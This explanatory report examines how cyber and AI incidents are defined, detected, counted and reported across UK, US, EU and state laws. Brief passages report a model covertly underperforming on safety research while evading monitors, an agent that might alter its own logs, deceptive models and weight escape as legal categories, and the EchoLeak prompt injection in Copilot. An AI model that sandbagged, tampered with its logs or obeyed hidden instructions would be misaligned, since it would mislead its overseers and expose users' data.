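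CIR Magazine's headline *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* overstates the rate of highly significant attacks. As the article itself explains, four a week is the rate for the 204 nationally significant incidents. The 18 highly significant ones work out at about one every three weeks.

Some accounts of the categories were also inaccurate. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) described nationally significant incidents as having caused sustained disruption to essential services or affected national security. That is close to the test for Category 1, which no incident reached that year. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, put the 18 in the top category, but they were in the second. Horne himself told an audience that over half of the incidents handled were nationally significant, although 204 out of 429 is slightly under half.

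A different confusion followed a lecture Horne gave in June 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London. He said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and that about 75% of them appeared to involve hostile states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) dated all of them between January and May. Particle.news's *UK Critical Infrastructure Hit by 200 State-Linked Cyber Incidents, NCSC Warns* (2026) gave the same five months and called the number a surge.

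The correct period is twelve months. Newswav quotes Horne: "Between June last year and this May, we managed more than 200". *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (Poireault, 2026) gives the same dates. Using five months instead raises the monthly rate from about 17 to 40. Computer Weekly also attributes all 200 incidents to hostile states in its headline, but Horne attributed three-quarters to them.

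The 200 infrastructure incidents are also easy to confuse with the 204 nationally significant ones. The two counts cover different periods, and the first is based on who the victim was, while the second is based on how serious the attack was. The NCSC rated only 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, so many of the attacks on infrastructure were probably not serious enough to get that rating.

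### Sixteen out of 30,899

The United States counts far more incidents than Britain and classes a much smaller share as serious. In fiscal 2016, federal agencies reported 30,899 incidents, of which 16, or about one in 1,900, were "major". New counting rules had reduced that year's total. In Britain in 2024, about one in five handled incidents was nationally significant.

The American total includes lost laptops and staff breaking computer-use rules, while the British total contains only cases that the NCSC had picked out as needing its help. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that British incidents were 400 times as likely to be grave.

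A share of serious incidents means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of, even when the figures come from a single agency. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, counted 1,164 incidents in the first three months of 2026. Of these, 77 needed specialist support and three were highly significant. Those three are 0.3% of all incidents but 4% of the ones that needed specialist support, which is about the same as the British share for 2025. Three cases are too few to prove that the two countries face similar risks.

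In the United States, a cyber incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. OMB later made unauthorised access to the personal data of 100,000 or more people enough by itself. The Interior Department's accidental exposure of 147,000 personnel records therefore qualified in 2023 on size alone.

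A high threshold filters out trivial events but leaves too few incidents to show a trend. If major incidents occurred independently at a constant average rate of 16 a year, chance alone would usually put the yearly count between about 8 and 24. The count fell from 16 in 2016 to 11 in 2023, which is well within that range. Real counts vary even more because one flaw can cause several incidents at once.

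### The proposed American rule for private operators

Most private companies in the United States have no general duty to tell the federal government about a cyberattack. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will change this for many operators in fields such as energy, transport and health. They will have 72 hours to report a "substantial" incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In April 2024 CISA proposed that an incident should count as substantial if it leads to any one of these results:

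1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information system or network
2. a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes
3. a disruption of its ability to do business, run industrial operations, or deliver goods or services
4. unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised cloud or other hosting provider, a managed service provider, or the supply chain

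The ransomware attack on the freight company would meet the first and third criteria if the company was large enough for the rule to cover it.

Business groups objected that the definition was too broad and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. They have a case. The first two criteria contain the words "substantial" and "serious", but the third requires only "a disruption", and the fourth requires no damage beyond the access itself. After a campaign like the one against MOVEit, every covered organisation whose files the attackers reached through the product could have to report, even if it lost nothing of value.

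CISA answered that the criteria follow the minimum Congress set in the 2022 Act. It also listed events it would not normally expect organisations to report, such as a brief outage of a website that provides no critical service, or malicious software that antivirus tools catch in time. It argued that it needs many reports to spot trends across industries. It expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports by 2033.

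An official who has to help victims this week needs a threshold high enough that only a few, serious reports come in, while a statistician needs a lower one, because an attack that fails at one company may succeed at the next and because larger counts are less affected by chance. A short form for minor incidents could serve both, as long as CISA published the counts of minor and serious incidents separately.

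In October 2026, a year after the deadline Congress had set, the rule went to the White House for the last review before publication. Operators don't have to report under it yet, and the final criteria may differ from the proposal.

### Thresholds with numbers in finance

The European Union has gone furthest in replacing adjectives with numbers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to report major incidents. An incident that affects a critical service is major if it passes at least two of these tests:

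| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of financial counterparties, or more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions |
| Duration | More than 24 hours in total, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function |
| Geography | Effects in at least two EU countries |
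| Cost | More than €100,000 in costs and losses |
| Data | A loss of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints from clients |

If an attacker gets into the systems behind a critical service and could cause a loss of data, the incident is major without having to meet a second test. An incident can also meet the client test by affecting especially important clients or counterparties.

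Suppose a bank has 2 million clients and a fault blocks card payments for 150,000 of them. That is only 7.5% of clients, but it is more than 100,000, so the incident passes the client test. If the fault lasts three hours, the incident also passes the duration test and counts as major. If engineers fix the fault in 90 minutes and the incident passes no other test, the bank doesn't have to report it. The faster repair keeps the incident out of the statistics, although the fault was just as likely to happen.

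Numerical thresholds make two firms more likely to agree on whether an incident is serious enough to count, but applying them still takes judgement. A bank has to estimate its costs, often before it knows them, and someone has to decide which services are critical.

DORA also requires a firm to treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent cause, and together meet the criteria. Two of the 90-minute card failures could therefore count as one major incident, even though neither would count alone.

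### The thresholds in AI law

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As written, the definition counts any breach of the fundamental rights obligations, but counts harm to property only if it is serious.

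An incident can meet the definition without anyone having a duty to report it. Providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for deciding who gets public benefits, must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk.

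A voluntary code of practice for these developers sets the same reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for most kinds of harm, and adds a 5-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including the theft of its weights. A company that follows the code may therefore report a theft before any of the four harms has occurred.

California's law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, the deceptive model and the theft of weights that results in death or injury, came up among the definitions of an AI incident. The other two are a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion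 in property damage. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

A single injury is therefore enough in cases of theft or lost control, but a death is not enough if the model that contributed to it was under normal control. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

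New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally used a different test. The version legislators passed in June 2025 defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, again arising in certain ways. Developers also had to report some events before any such harm occurred, if the events gave demonstrable evidence that the harm had become more likely. These included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of its controls. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report.

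| Law | Who must report | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | August 2026 in the original Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as benefits to as late as December 2027 |
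| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027 |

These dates also affect the counts. New York requires no reports before 2027, so a chart that shows earlier years as zeros would be misleading.

### Three cases under four sets of rules

Three events make the differences easier to see. In the first, a man dies by suicide after a general-purpose chatbot encourages him. In the second, thieves copy the weights of a leading model, but nobody has yet been harmed. In the third, software wrongly refuses a woman a housing benefit because it treats people of her national origin as likely fraudsters. The table assumes that each duty has taken effect and that the law covers the developer or provider. The New York column uses the 2025 text.

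| Case | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after chatbot conversations | No, unless the chatbot is a high-risk system | Yes, if the model led to the death directly or indirectly | Probably not | No |
| Stolen model, no harm yet | No | Yes, under the code | No | Yes, if there is evidence of a greater risk of critical harm |
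| Discriminatory refusal of a benefit | Yes | Only if such a model contributed | No | No |

Whether the suicide counts depends mostly on its causal link to the chatbot. The European definition accepts an indirect link, but a developer that sees only a conversation log may never learn that the user died. In California, one death is far below the threshold of 50. A lawyer could argue that the chatbot was out of control, but that argument looks weak because the developer could still change it or switch it off.

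The theft is the only case that the cyber schemes would also cover. The NCSC could rate it if the developer were British, and CISA could count it as a substantial loss of confidentiality, its first criterion, if the developer were covered. California requires a death or injury, which might come a year later and in another country. Someone would then have to establish that the attacker had used the stolen copy and not one of the many models that anyone can download, which would be unnecessary under a rule that counted the theft itself.

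Whether the benefit refusal meets the threshold can depend on why the software refused the woman. If it had refused her because it misread her income, she would have lost the same amount of money, but it would be harder to show a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

California's count is likely to be very small because its threshold is high. Even a year with no reports would be weak evidence of safety. If critical safety incidents happened independently at an average rate of three a year, and developers reported every one, there would be a 5% chance of a year with none. Several years without reports would be better evidence that the rate was low, but only for the events the law covers.

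None of the four sets of rules has a test for recurring failures like DORA's. A benefits agency's software might wrongly refuse 5,000 people a small payment, and each mistake might look too minor to report. A rule that added up errors with the same cause would make them reportable as one incident, and the report could give the number of people affected.

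## Whether an incident is noticed and traced to its cause

A rule that adds up small errors, like DORA's, helps only if someone notices the errors. If a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses people, each of them may assume that the refusal was correct. Every count leaves out the incidents that nobody noticed, so when detection improves, the total rises even if no more incidents happened than before.

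### Better detection and higher counts

US federal agencies reported 9.9% more incidents in fiscal 2023 than a year earlier. According to OMB's *FY23 FISMA Report* (2024), agencies mostly attributed the increase to better detection by their security teams, more automation and training, and changes in how they track events. The mix of incidents fits this explanation. "Minor" incidents rose by 5,396 while the total rose by only 2,892, so incidents at all other severity levels together fell by 2,504. Staff may have found more small incidents, but they may also have rated some incidents as minor that they would previously have rated at another level.

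Audits by the agencies' inspectors general give reason for doubt. That year the inspectors found improvement on 18 of their 20 core security measures, but scores for detecting and analysing incidents fell. OMB's own detection score rose, though it reflects activities such as running staged attacks and doesn't measure what share of real intrusions staff notice.

Nobody can directly measure the share of intrusions that staff notice, because no one knows how many they missed. An agency can estimate it by staging attacks, since it knows how many it launched. If agencies published the share of staged attacks that their defenders caught each year, analysts could at least tell whether detection had improved, though real intruders may be harder to spot than hired ones.

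Detection was a known weakness in earlier years. In OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2017, the median agency rating on a five-level scale was 3 for four security functions and 2 for the fifth, detection. Agencies reported 35,277 incidents that year and 32,211 in 2023. If they missed more incidents in 2017 than in 2023, the true fall was larger than the reported one.

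### How long intruders go unnoticed

Some incidents enter the figures long after they happen. In November 2015, before retiring from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, an employee copied more than 10,000 files onto two thumb drives. Nobody detected this until 1 September 2016. OMB listed it among the five major incidents of fiscal 2017, which began that October.

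Other incidents are discovered sooner. MeriTalk's *OMB Reports Small Downtick in Cyber Incidents in FY2022* describes a criminal who began attacking a student loan website in June 2022 and stayed on the system until July, when someone noticed. At the freight company, the intruder stayed for two weeks and then left a ransom note.

Faster discovery raises an incident count only temporarily. Suppose 100 intrusions begin every month and victims discover each one ten months later, so they discover 1,200 a year. If the delay shrinks to two months over one year, victims discover the usual 1,200 that year plus 800 from eight months of backlog, for a total of 2,000. The next year's count returns to 1,200. A chart would show a surge and then a drop, even though the rate of intrusions never changed. But if victims start finding intrusions they would otherwise never have found, the count stays higher.

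Average discovery times can mislead too, because they leave out every intrusion that nobody has found. They also depend on what the intruders want, since spies try to stay hidden while extortionists have to make contact to get paid. If more intruders turn to ransomware, the average time to discovery will fall even if defenders are no better at finding intrusions.

Sometimes an outsider finds an intrusion before the victim does, as when the British NCSC warned the organisations affected. A count that includes such cases depends partly on how hard the outsider looks.

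### Incidents with no known cause

An agency can notice an incident without knowing how it happened. Federal agencies have to name the attack vector, which is how an attacker got in or data got out. One option is "other", which covers both methods that fit no other category and causes the agency could not identify. The table gives the share of incidents labeled "other" for six years, using OMB's figures and, for 2019 and 2020, those in GovWin IQ's *OMB Cybersecurity Metrics Show Agencies Struggle to Report Effectively* (2021).

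| Fiscal year | All incidents | Other or unknown vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30,899 | 11,866 | 38% |
| 2017 | 35,277 | 10,818 | 31% |
| 2019 | 28,581 | 7,240 | 25% |
| 2020 | 30,819 | 10,102 | 33% |
| 2022 | 29,319 | 11,144 | 38% |
| 2023 | 32,211 | 5,687 | 18% |

The share fell, rose back to where it started and then more than halved in a year. Investigators' skills are unlikely to have changed that much in both directions. Some of the movement probably reflects how carefully staff filled in the form. OMB responded to the jump in 2020 by saying that agencies needed to categorise incidents properly.

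When the share of incidents with an unknown cause falls, the other categories grow. Between 2022 and 2023, the unknown category shrank by 5,457 incidents while the total grew by 2,892, so the named categories gained 8,349. Nearly two-thirds of that gain could have come from agencies naming a cause they would previously have left blank. Recorded incidents of phishing, in which attackers use deceptive emails, doubled from 3,011 to 6,198, but the number of attacks may not have doubled. GovWin IQ's *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Metrics Indicate Opportunities* (2024) suggests that better classification probably also explains increases of between 47% and 482% in four smaller categories.

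### Attacks that never reach the record

Security software can also lower a count by stopping events before anyone records them. If a filter deletes a malicious email before delivery, no one opens or reports it.

Staff misuse of computers works the same way. OMB thinks many agencies can detect when an employee breaks the rules but have no automatic way to prevent it. When an employee at such an agency installs a forbidden game, it counts as an incident, but the same attempt would not count if software blocked it. There were 12,261 such incidents in 2023, so wider use of blocking could cut the federal total by thousands.

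Reported information security incidents at US federal agencies fell in fiscal year 2016. An official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, attributed the drop to reporting changes and to the deployment of "cyber security technology", according to Defense Daily's *Reported Information Security Incidents By Federal Agencies Fell In FY ’16*.

EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, a federal system that filtered emails and blocked connections to known malicious addresses, was spreading at the time. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2017, Jeanette Manfra of the Department of Homeland Security said its coverage had grown from 38% to 93% over the past year. It is a plausible cause of some of the drop, but fiscal 2016 ended in September 2016, so part of the expansion may have come too late. In fiscal 2017, with the system in wide use, reported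 phishing incidents more than doubled, from 3,292 to 7,328, so if the filter was keeping phishing emails out of the record, something else raised the count by more than the filter lowered it.

The total can't show how much each effect contributed. In a simple model, the total is the number of attempted attacks, times the share that gets past the filters, times the share of those that staff notice. The table shows one year and two very different versions of the next.

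| | Year 1 | Year 2, safer | Year 2, more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share blocked unrecorded | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Attacks that get through | 5,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Share of those that staff notice | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents counted | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Officials can usually find a flattering explanation for each year's figure. FedScoop reported that OMB attributed an 8% fall in 2019 to better risk management. In 2023, agencies attributed a rise to better detection. Either explanation may be true, but if a fall means better security and a rise means better monitoring, no change in the total would count as bad news. OMB was more careful in 2018, when no agency reported a major incident. It called this encouraging but warned against drawing conclusions, according to Security Magazine's *Federal Agencies Faced 31,107 Cybersecurity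 Incidents in 2018*.

### Noticing harm and recognising AI

Federal statistics count a cyber incident even when its cause is unknown, and the "other" row shows roughly how many of these there are. The AI databases have no equivalent row. They omit any harm that nobody has connected to an AI system, and no one can say how many harms are missing for that reason.

Someone therefore has to notice the harm and recognise that AI contributed to it. The bromide case would have looked like an ordinary poisoning if the man had not told his doctors how he chose his diet. A woman who sends money to a fraudster after hearing what sounds like her son on the phone soon learns that the money is gone, but she may never find out whether the voice was an AI clone or someone's impression of him.

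AI-assisted hacking is especially hard to recognise because victims see the intrusion but seldom the attacker's tools. Anthropic, which could see how the attackers were using its product, revealed Claude Code's role in the 2025 espionage campaign. Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish trends for AI-enabled cyberattacks and for deepfake scams, which use faked video or audio, but had to label both unclassifiable. Attackers don't disclose their tools, and failed attacks go unreported.

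People can also blame AI for incidents in which it played no part. After a well-publicised death, more families may check a relative's chat history, and some will attribute the death to a chatbot that made no difference. Because the AI Incident Database accepts allegations, publicity can add mistaken cases to the count as well as real ones that people would otherwise have missed.

### Two cases and six filters

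The appendix to Mengesha and colleagues' paper lists six filters that an AI incident must pass to enter a public database. The table applies them to two cases. In the first, which is the paper's example of an incident that is easy to count, an American chatbot produces a shocking reply, the reply goes viral and the company issues a statement. In the second, which is hypothetical, software rejects a job application because of the applicant's age.

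| Filter | Shocking chatbot reply | Unfair rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | The user reads the reply | The applicant gets a standard email and cannot compare herself with others |
| Attribution: someone recognises an AI failure | Everyone knows a chatbot wrote it | She may think a recruiter read her application |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | The user takes a screenshot | The software may store a score without a reason, and the employer may delete it |
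| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | The user posts it online | Only the employer or the supplier could see the pattern |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | Many news outlets cover it in English | There is no story to find |
| Scope: the report fits the definition | Usually, though the harm may be slight | Yes, because discrimination violates her rights |

The rejection fits the definition at least as well as the chatbot reply, but it will almost never reach the last filter. The applicant can't notice the harm alone, because it shows up only when applicants' results are compared. A researcher could find it by sending the employer pairs of applications that differ only in age. Mengesha and colleagues put cases revealed by academic surveys or lawsuits in a middle group, with a moderate chance of inclusion.

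Invented numbers show how wide the gap can get. If the chatbot reply has a 95% chance of passing each filter, it has a 74% chance of passing all six. If the rejection's chances of passing the filters are 10%, 30%, 50%, 20%, 50% and 90%, in the order of the table, about one such case in 740 passes all six.

A new law might make employers tell applicants when software rejected them and why. If the chance that a discriminatory rejection is noticed then rises from 10% to 60%, and the chance that a noticed one is traced to the software rises from 30% to 90%, the database will contain 18 times as many of these cases. Newspapers could report a surge in AI discrimination even though it is no more common than before and applicants can now challenge it for the first time.

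### What an agent's logs would have to contain

AI agents make it harder to find a cause because they act over many steps. Imagine an agent that reads a company's email and pays its invoices. One day it pays a fraudster. The company notices the missing money, but the cause could be a mistaken employee, a hidden instruction in an email, a faulty payment tool or the model itself. Ezell and colleagues and Pustozerova and colleagues list the records that investigators need to tell such causes apart. The main ones are these, applied to the invoice case:

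| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the developer, the company and the user | Whether someone told the agent to make the payment |
| Everything the agent read, with its origin | Whether an email contained a hidden instruction |
| Reads and changes to the agent's memory | Whether an attacker planted false bank details weeks earlier |
| The model's written reasoning | How the agent interpreted the email |
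| Each use of a tool, with the details sent and the reply | Whether the agent chose the wrong account or the payment tool changed it |
| Permissions, approvals and messages from other agents | Who started the task, and whether a person approved the payment |
| Exact versions of the model and software, with a log of changes | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |

Even a full log may not show what caused an incident. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its action. A log might record a click at a point on a web page without recording that the button there was labelled "approve". Sometimes every component works as intended and the failure comes from how they interact. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs, so Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store them in a tamper-resistant form.

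Without such records, outsiders can describe a failure but not fully explain it. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices described what happened but left out the details that would show how and why the assistant followed the instructions.

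Logs also have to last until someone notices the harm. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for the logs it requires. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. If an agent had copied the bank regulator's files and nobody had noticed for ten months, a company that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted the evidence.

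### What AI providers can see

The provider of a popular chatbot is better placed to notice incidents than a hacked company is. A hacked company usually sees only its own network, and may have kept poor records of it. The chatbot provider can search millions of users' conversations on its own servers, including ones that no user would ever report. In October 2025, OpenAI used this access to estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a figure that would have been hard to get from a victim survey or news database.

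Such estimates are sensitive to small errors. Suppose a monitor checks 1 million users, correctly flags all 1,500 who show these signs, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 2,500 users in total. If the provider adjusts the monitor and it then wrongly flags 0.2%, the total rises by 40%, to about 3,500, even if what users wrote hasn't changed.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that the company's monitors mostly failed to catch a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

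The logs are also incomplete. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores none of their data, and a provider may have no logs for a model that people download and run on their own computers. Existing logs often record what the AI system did but not the harm. A hospital may know that a patient took a dangerous dose while the provider knows only that someone asked about the drug, and privacy rules can make it hard to link the two records.

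Central logs let a provider hold detection constant. When it improves its monitor, it can run the new version on samples of conversations from both last year and this year. If the published count rose but the new monitor finds the same failure rate in both samples, the rise came from the monitor. This requires keeping a representative sample from each year, which a 30-day retention period would rule out.

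## Whether those who know about an incident report it

A provider that finds a serious failure in its logs still has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Reporting propensity, the share of known incidents that people report, can change quickly because one new law or court case can affect many organisations' decisions at once.

### When silence pays

In the simplest model of this decision, an organisation compares two costs. Reporting brings lawyers' fees, worried customers and perhaps a lawsuit. Silence costs nothing unless someone finds out, in which case the organisation pays a penalty. It therefore reports when:

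**cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for silence**

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company £200,000, and the penalty for hiding it is £1 million. Staying silent costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below 20%. If journalists start looking for hidden incidents and raise that chance from 5% to 30%, the average cost of silence rises from £50,000 to £300,000, so the company starts reporting. The count then rises even though there are no more incidents than before.

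A higher chance of discovery can greatly increase the number of incidents reported. Suppose 100 companies have one incident each, their costs of reporting are spread evenly between zero and £500,000, and a company caught hiding an incident loses £1 million. Each company reports if doing so costs less than the expected loss from hiding the incident. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is £50,000 and 10 companies report. At 30%, it is £300,000 and 60 companies report, six times as many.

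Lowering the cost of reporting has the same effect. If a new law protects reports from use in court and the first company's cost falls to £40,000, reporting pays even at a 5% chance of discovery. Raising the penalty instead would also work, but at a 5% chance of discovery the penalty would have to exceed £4 million.

The model leaves out the lawsuits and bad publicity that usually follow discovery, just as they follow reporting. With these added to the penalty, an unreported incident would cost the company £1.2 million if discovered, and the break-even chance of discovery would drop to about 17%. The model also leaves out the benefits reporting can bring, such as help with the attack, and many organisations never make the calculation.

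### Who reports, and why others don't

The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. In the previous 12 months, 43% of the businesses and 28% of the charities had noticed a breach or attack. Only 40% of the affected businesses and 36% of the affected charities had told anyone outside the organisation about their most disruptive breach or attack.

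Few affected businesses told an agency that publishes statistics. Among the 204 businesses that told an outsider other than an IT provider or a parent company, 26% told their bank or card company, which may be able to stop a payment. Only 9% told Action Fraud, a national reporting service for fraud and cybercrime, and 6% told the police. At most 40% of affected businesses were in this group, so no more than about 2.4% of affected businesses can have told the police about their worst breach, and no more than about 6% can have told either the police or Action Fraud.

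Among those that did not report a breach, 72% of businesses and 73% of charities said it was not significant enough. That is believable, since the median cost of the worst breach was £0. Of the businesses, 10% did not know whom to tell, and 5% thought reporting would make no difference. One charity that had paid a fraudulent invoice did not know it was supposed to report the fraud. Fear of punishment is not among the main reasons, which suggests that most were not covering anything up, although a company that hides a breach from a regulator might hide it from a survey too.

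A police count would therefore greatly understate the number of breaches, but much of what it missed would be minor. It would also be sensitive to small changes in reporting behaviour. The share of charities in the equivalent group that told the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, rose from 5% to 16% in a year. If that rise were real and applied to all charities, the regulator would receive about three times as many reports from them without any more breaches. The rise may not be real, because the latest figure is based on only 91 charities.

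Fear matters more when the person reporting may be at fault. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Individuals often stay silent because they fear being identified and punished. Both individuals and companies commonly cite fear of legal liability. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though what they would actually do may differ.

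### What compulsion does to a count

A legal duty to report adds a penalty for not reporting, which can change a count substantially. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main database of the US Food and Drug Administration.

A duty to report can also reduce the harm it reveals. A 2023 study by Kesari, summarised by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% when US states required companies to report cyber incidents to the state's attorney general. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report. Such a law could therefore increase the number of incident reports while reducing identity theft.

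Companies also use gaps in the rules to avoid reporting. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

Requiring companies to report incidents can lead to too many reports as well as too few. Since 18 December 2023, the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has required listed companies to disclose "material" cyber incidents, roughly those that would matter to an investor. They report these under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public notice of important events. Some companies filed under this item before they knew whether an incident was material, and others later decided that theirs was not. According to an article on Mondaq, some companies feared that the SEC would fault them for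 reporting late.

On 21 May 2024, the head of the SEC's corporate finance division encouraged companies to use a different item, such as 8.01, for incidents that were immaterial or not yet assessed, so that they would not be mixed with material ones. The statement, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024), was advice and did not change the rule.

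Two law firms counted the filings. *Cyber Incidents* (2024), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, gives Gibson Dunn's count up to 22 May 2024, and Debevoise (2025) counted through the end of that year. The table combines the two counts, so its figures for Item 1.05 filings after the statement are approximate.

| | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using Item 1.05 (material incidents) | 17 | About 9 |
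| Companies using Item 8.01 (other events) | 6 | 28 |
| Total | 23 | About 37 |
| Item 1.05 companies that named a material impact at first | 2 | 5 |

The first period lasted about five months and the second just over seven. The number of companies using Item 1.05 fell from more than three a month to just over one, while the total stayed at about five a month. Anyone who counted only Item 1.05 would have concluded that serious incidents at listed companies had dropped by almost two-thirds. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a third law firm, covered a different period, starting in April 2024, and also found more companies using Item 8.01 (26) than Item 1.05 (15).

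The advice did make Item 1.05 filings more informative. Before it, 2 of the 17 companies named a material impact in their first filing, compared with about 5 of 9 afterwards. The choice of unit also affects the count. The first 17 companies made 26 filings, including amendments, so counting filings instead of companies would have given a total about 50% higher.

This over-reporting fits the simple model. When a company can't tell whether an incident passes the threshold and might be penalized for not reporting it, an unnecessary report takes little effort and protects it from the penalty. AI laws that use words such as "serious" may also lead to over-reporting, at least until regulators show how they interpret them.

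Penalizing companies for not reporting incidents also gives them a reason to know less, because they can hide only what they know about. Wei and Heim point out that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear litigation. That would lower the share of incidents that anyone can trace to a cause, even if companies reported every incident they understood.

### What happens when reporters lose protection

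Aviation has the most experience with the opposite approach, making reporting safe. Two European cases give a rough idea of how much this matters.

*Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) describes how freedom of information law forced Denmark's civil aviation authority to reveal the contents of flight safety reports in 1997. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996.

In 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned their take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in FlightGlobal that Dutch controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports.

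Neither case has a comparison group, and other things may have changed at the same time. But flying is very unlikely to have become twice as safe in either country within a year or two. The Dutch case suggests that a prosecution can deter people from reporting even when no one is sentenced.

In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that aviation staff had to report incidents, the authority could not disclose their reports, and prosecutors could not use the reports against them. Over the next two years, the number of flight reports was more than 75% higher than under the old system, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to a conference of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002. About 24% came from air traffic control, and these were largely about events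 that had previously gone unreported.

The duty to report, the confidentiality and the immunity began together, so the increase can't show how much each contributed. The halving after 1997 is better evidence of confidentiality's effect, because the main known change was that outsiders could read the reports.

A successful scheme can also make a problem look worse at first. In autumn 2002 the Danish authority ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission. Christensen gives the yearly number for private aviation as 23 in 2002, then 52, 31, 18 and 9 in the next four years. The campaign may have first taught pilots to recognise and report incursions and then helped to prevent them, although it would have looked like a failure after one year.

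### Whether protection shields negligence

The American version is older, and its history includes a long argument about whether immunity lets people escape responsibility. After an airliner crashed in Virginia in 1974 and killed 92 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting hazards. Pilots and their organisations distrusted it because the FAA also punished pilots who broke its rules. In 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots.

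*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a new system in which pilots had five days to send NASA a report. Staff could phone the pilot for more details before removing all names, which they aimed to do within 72 hours. If someone had reported an incident in time, the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved, including people who had not reported it. The waiver did not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence or deliberate misconduct if it had evidence from elsewhere. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year, although the designers had expected 2,000.

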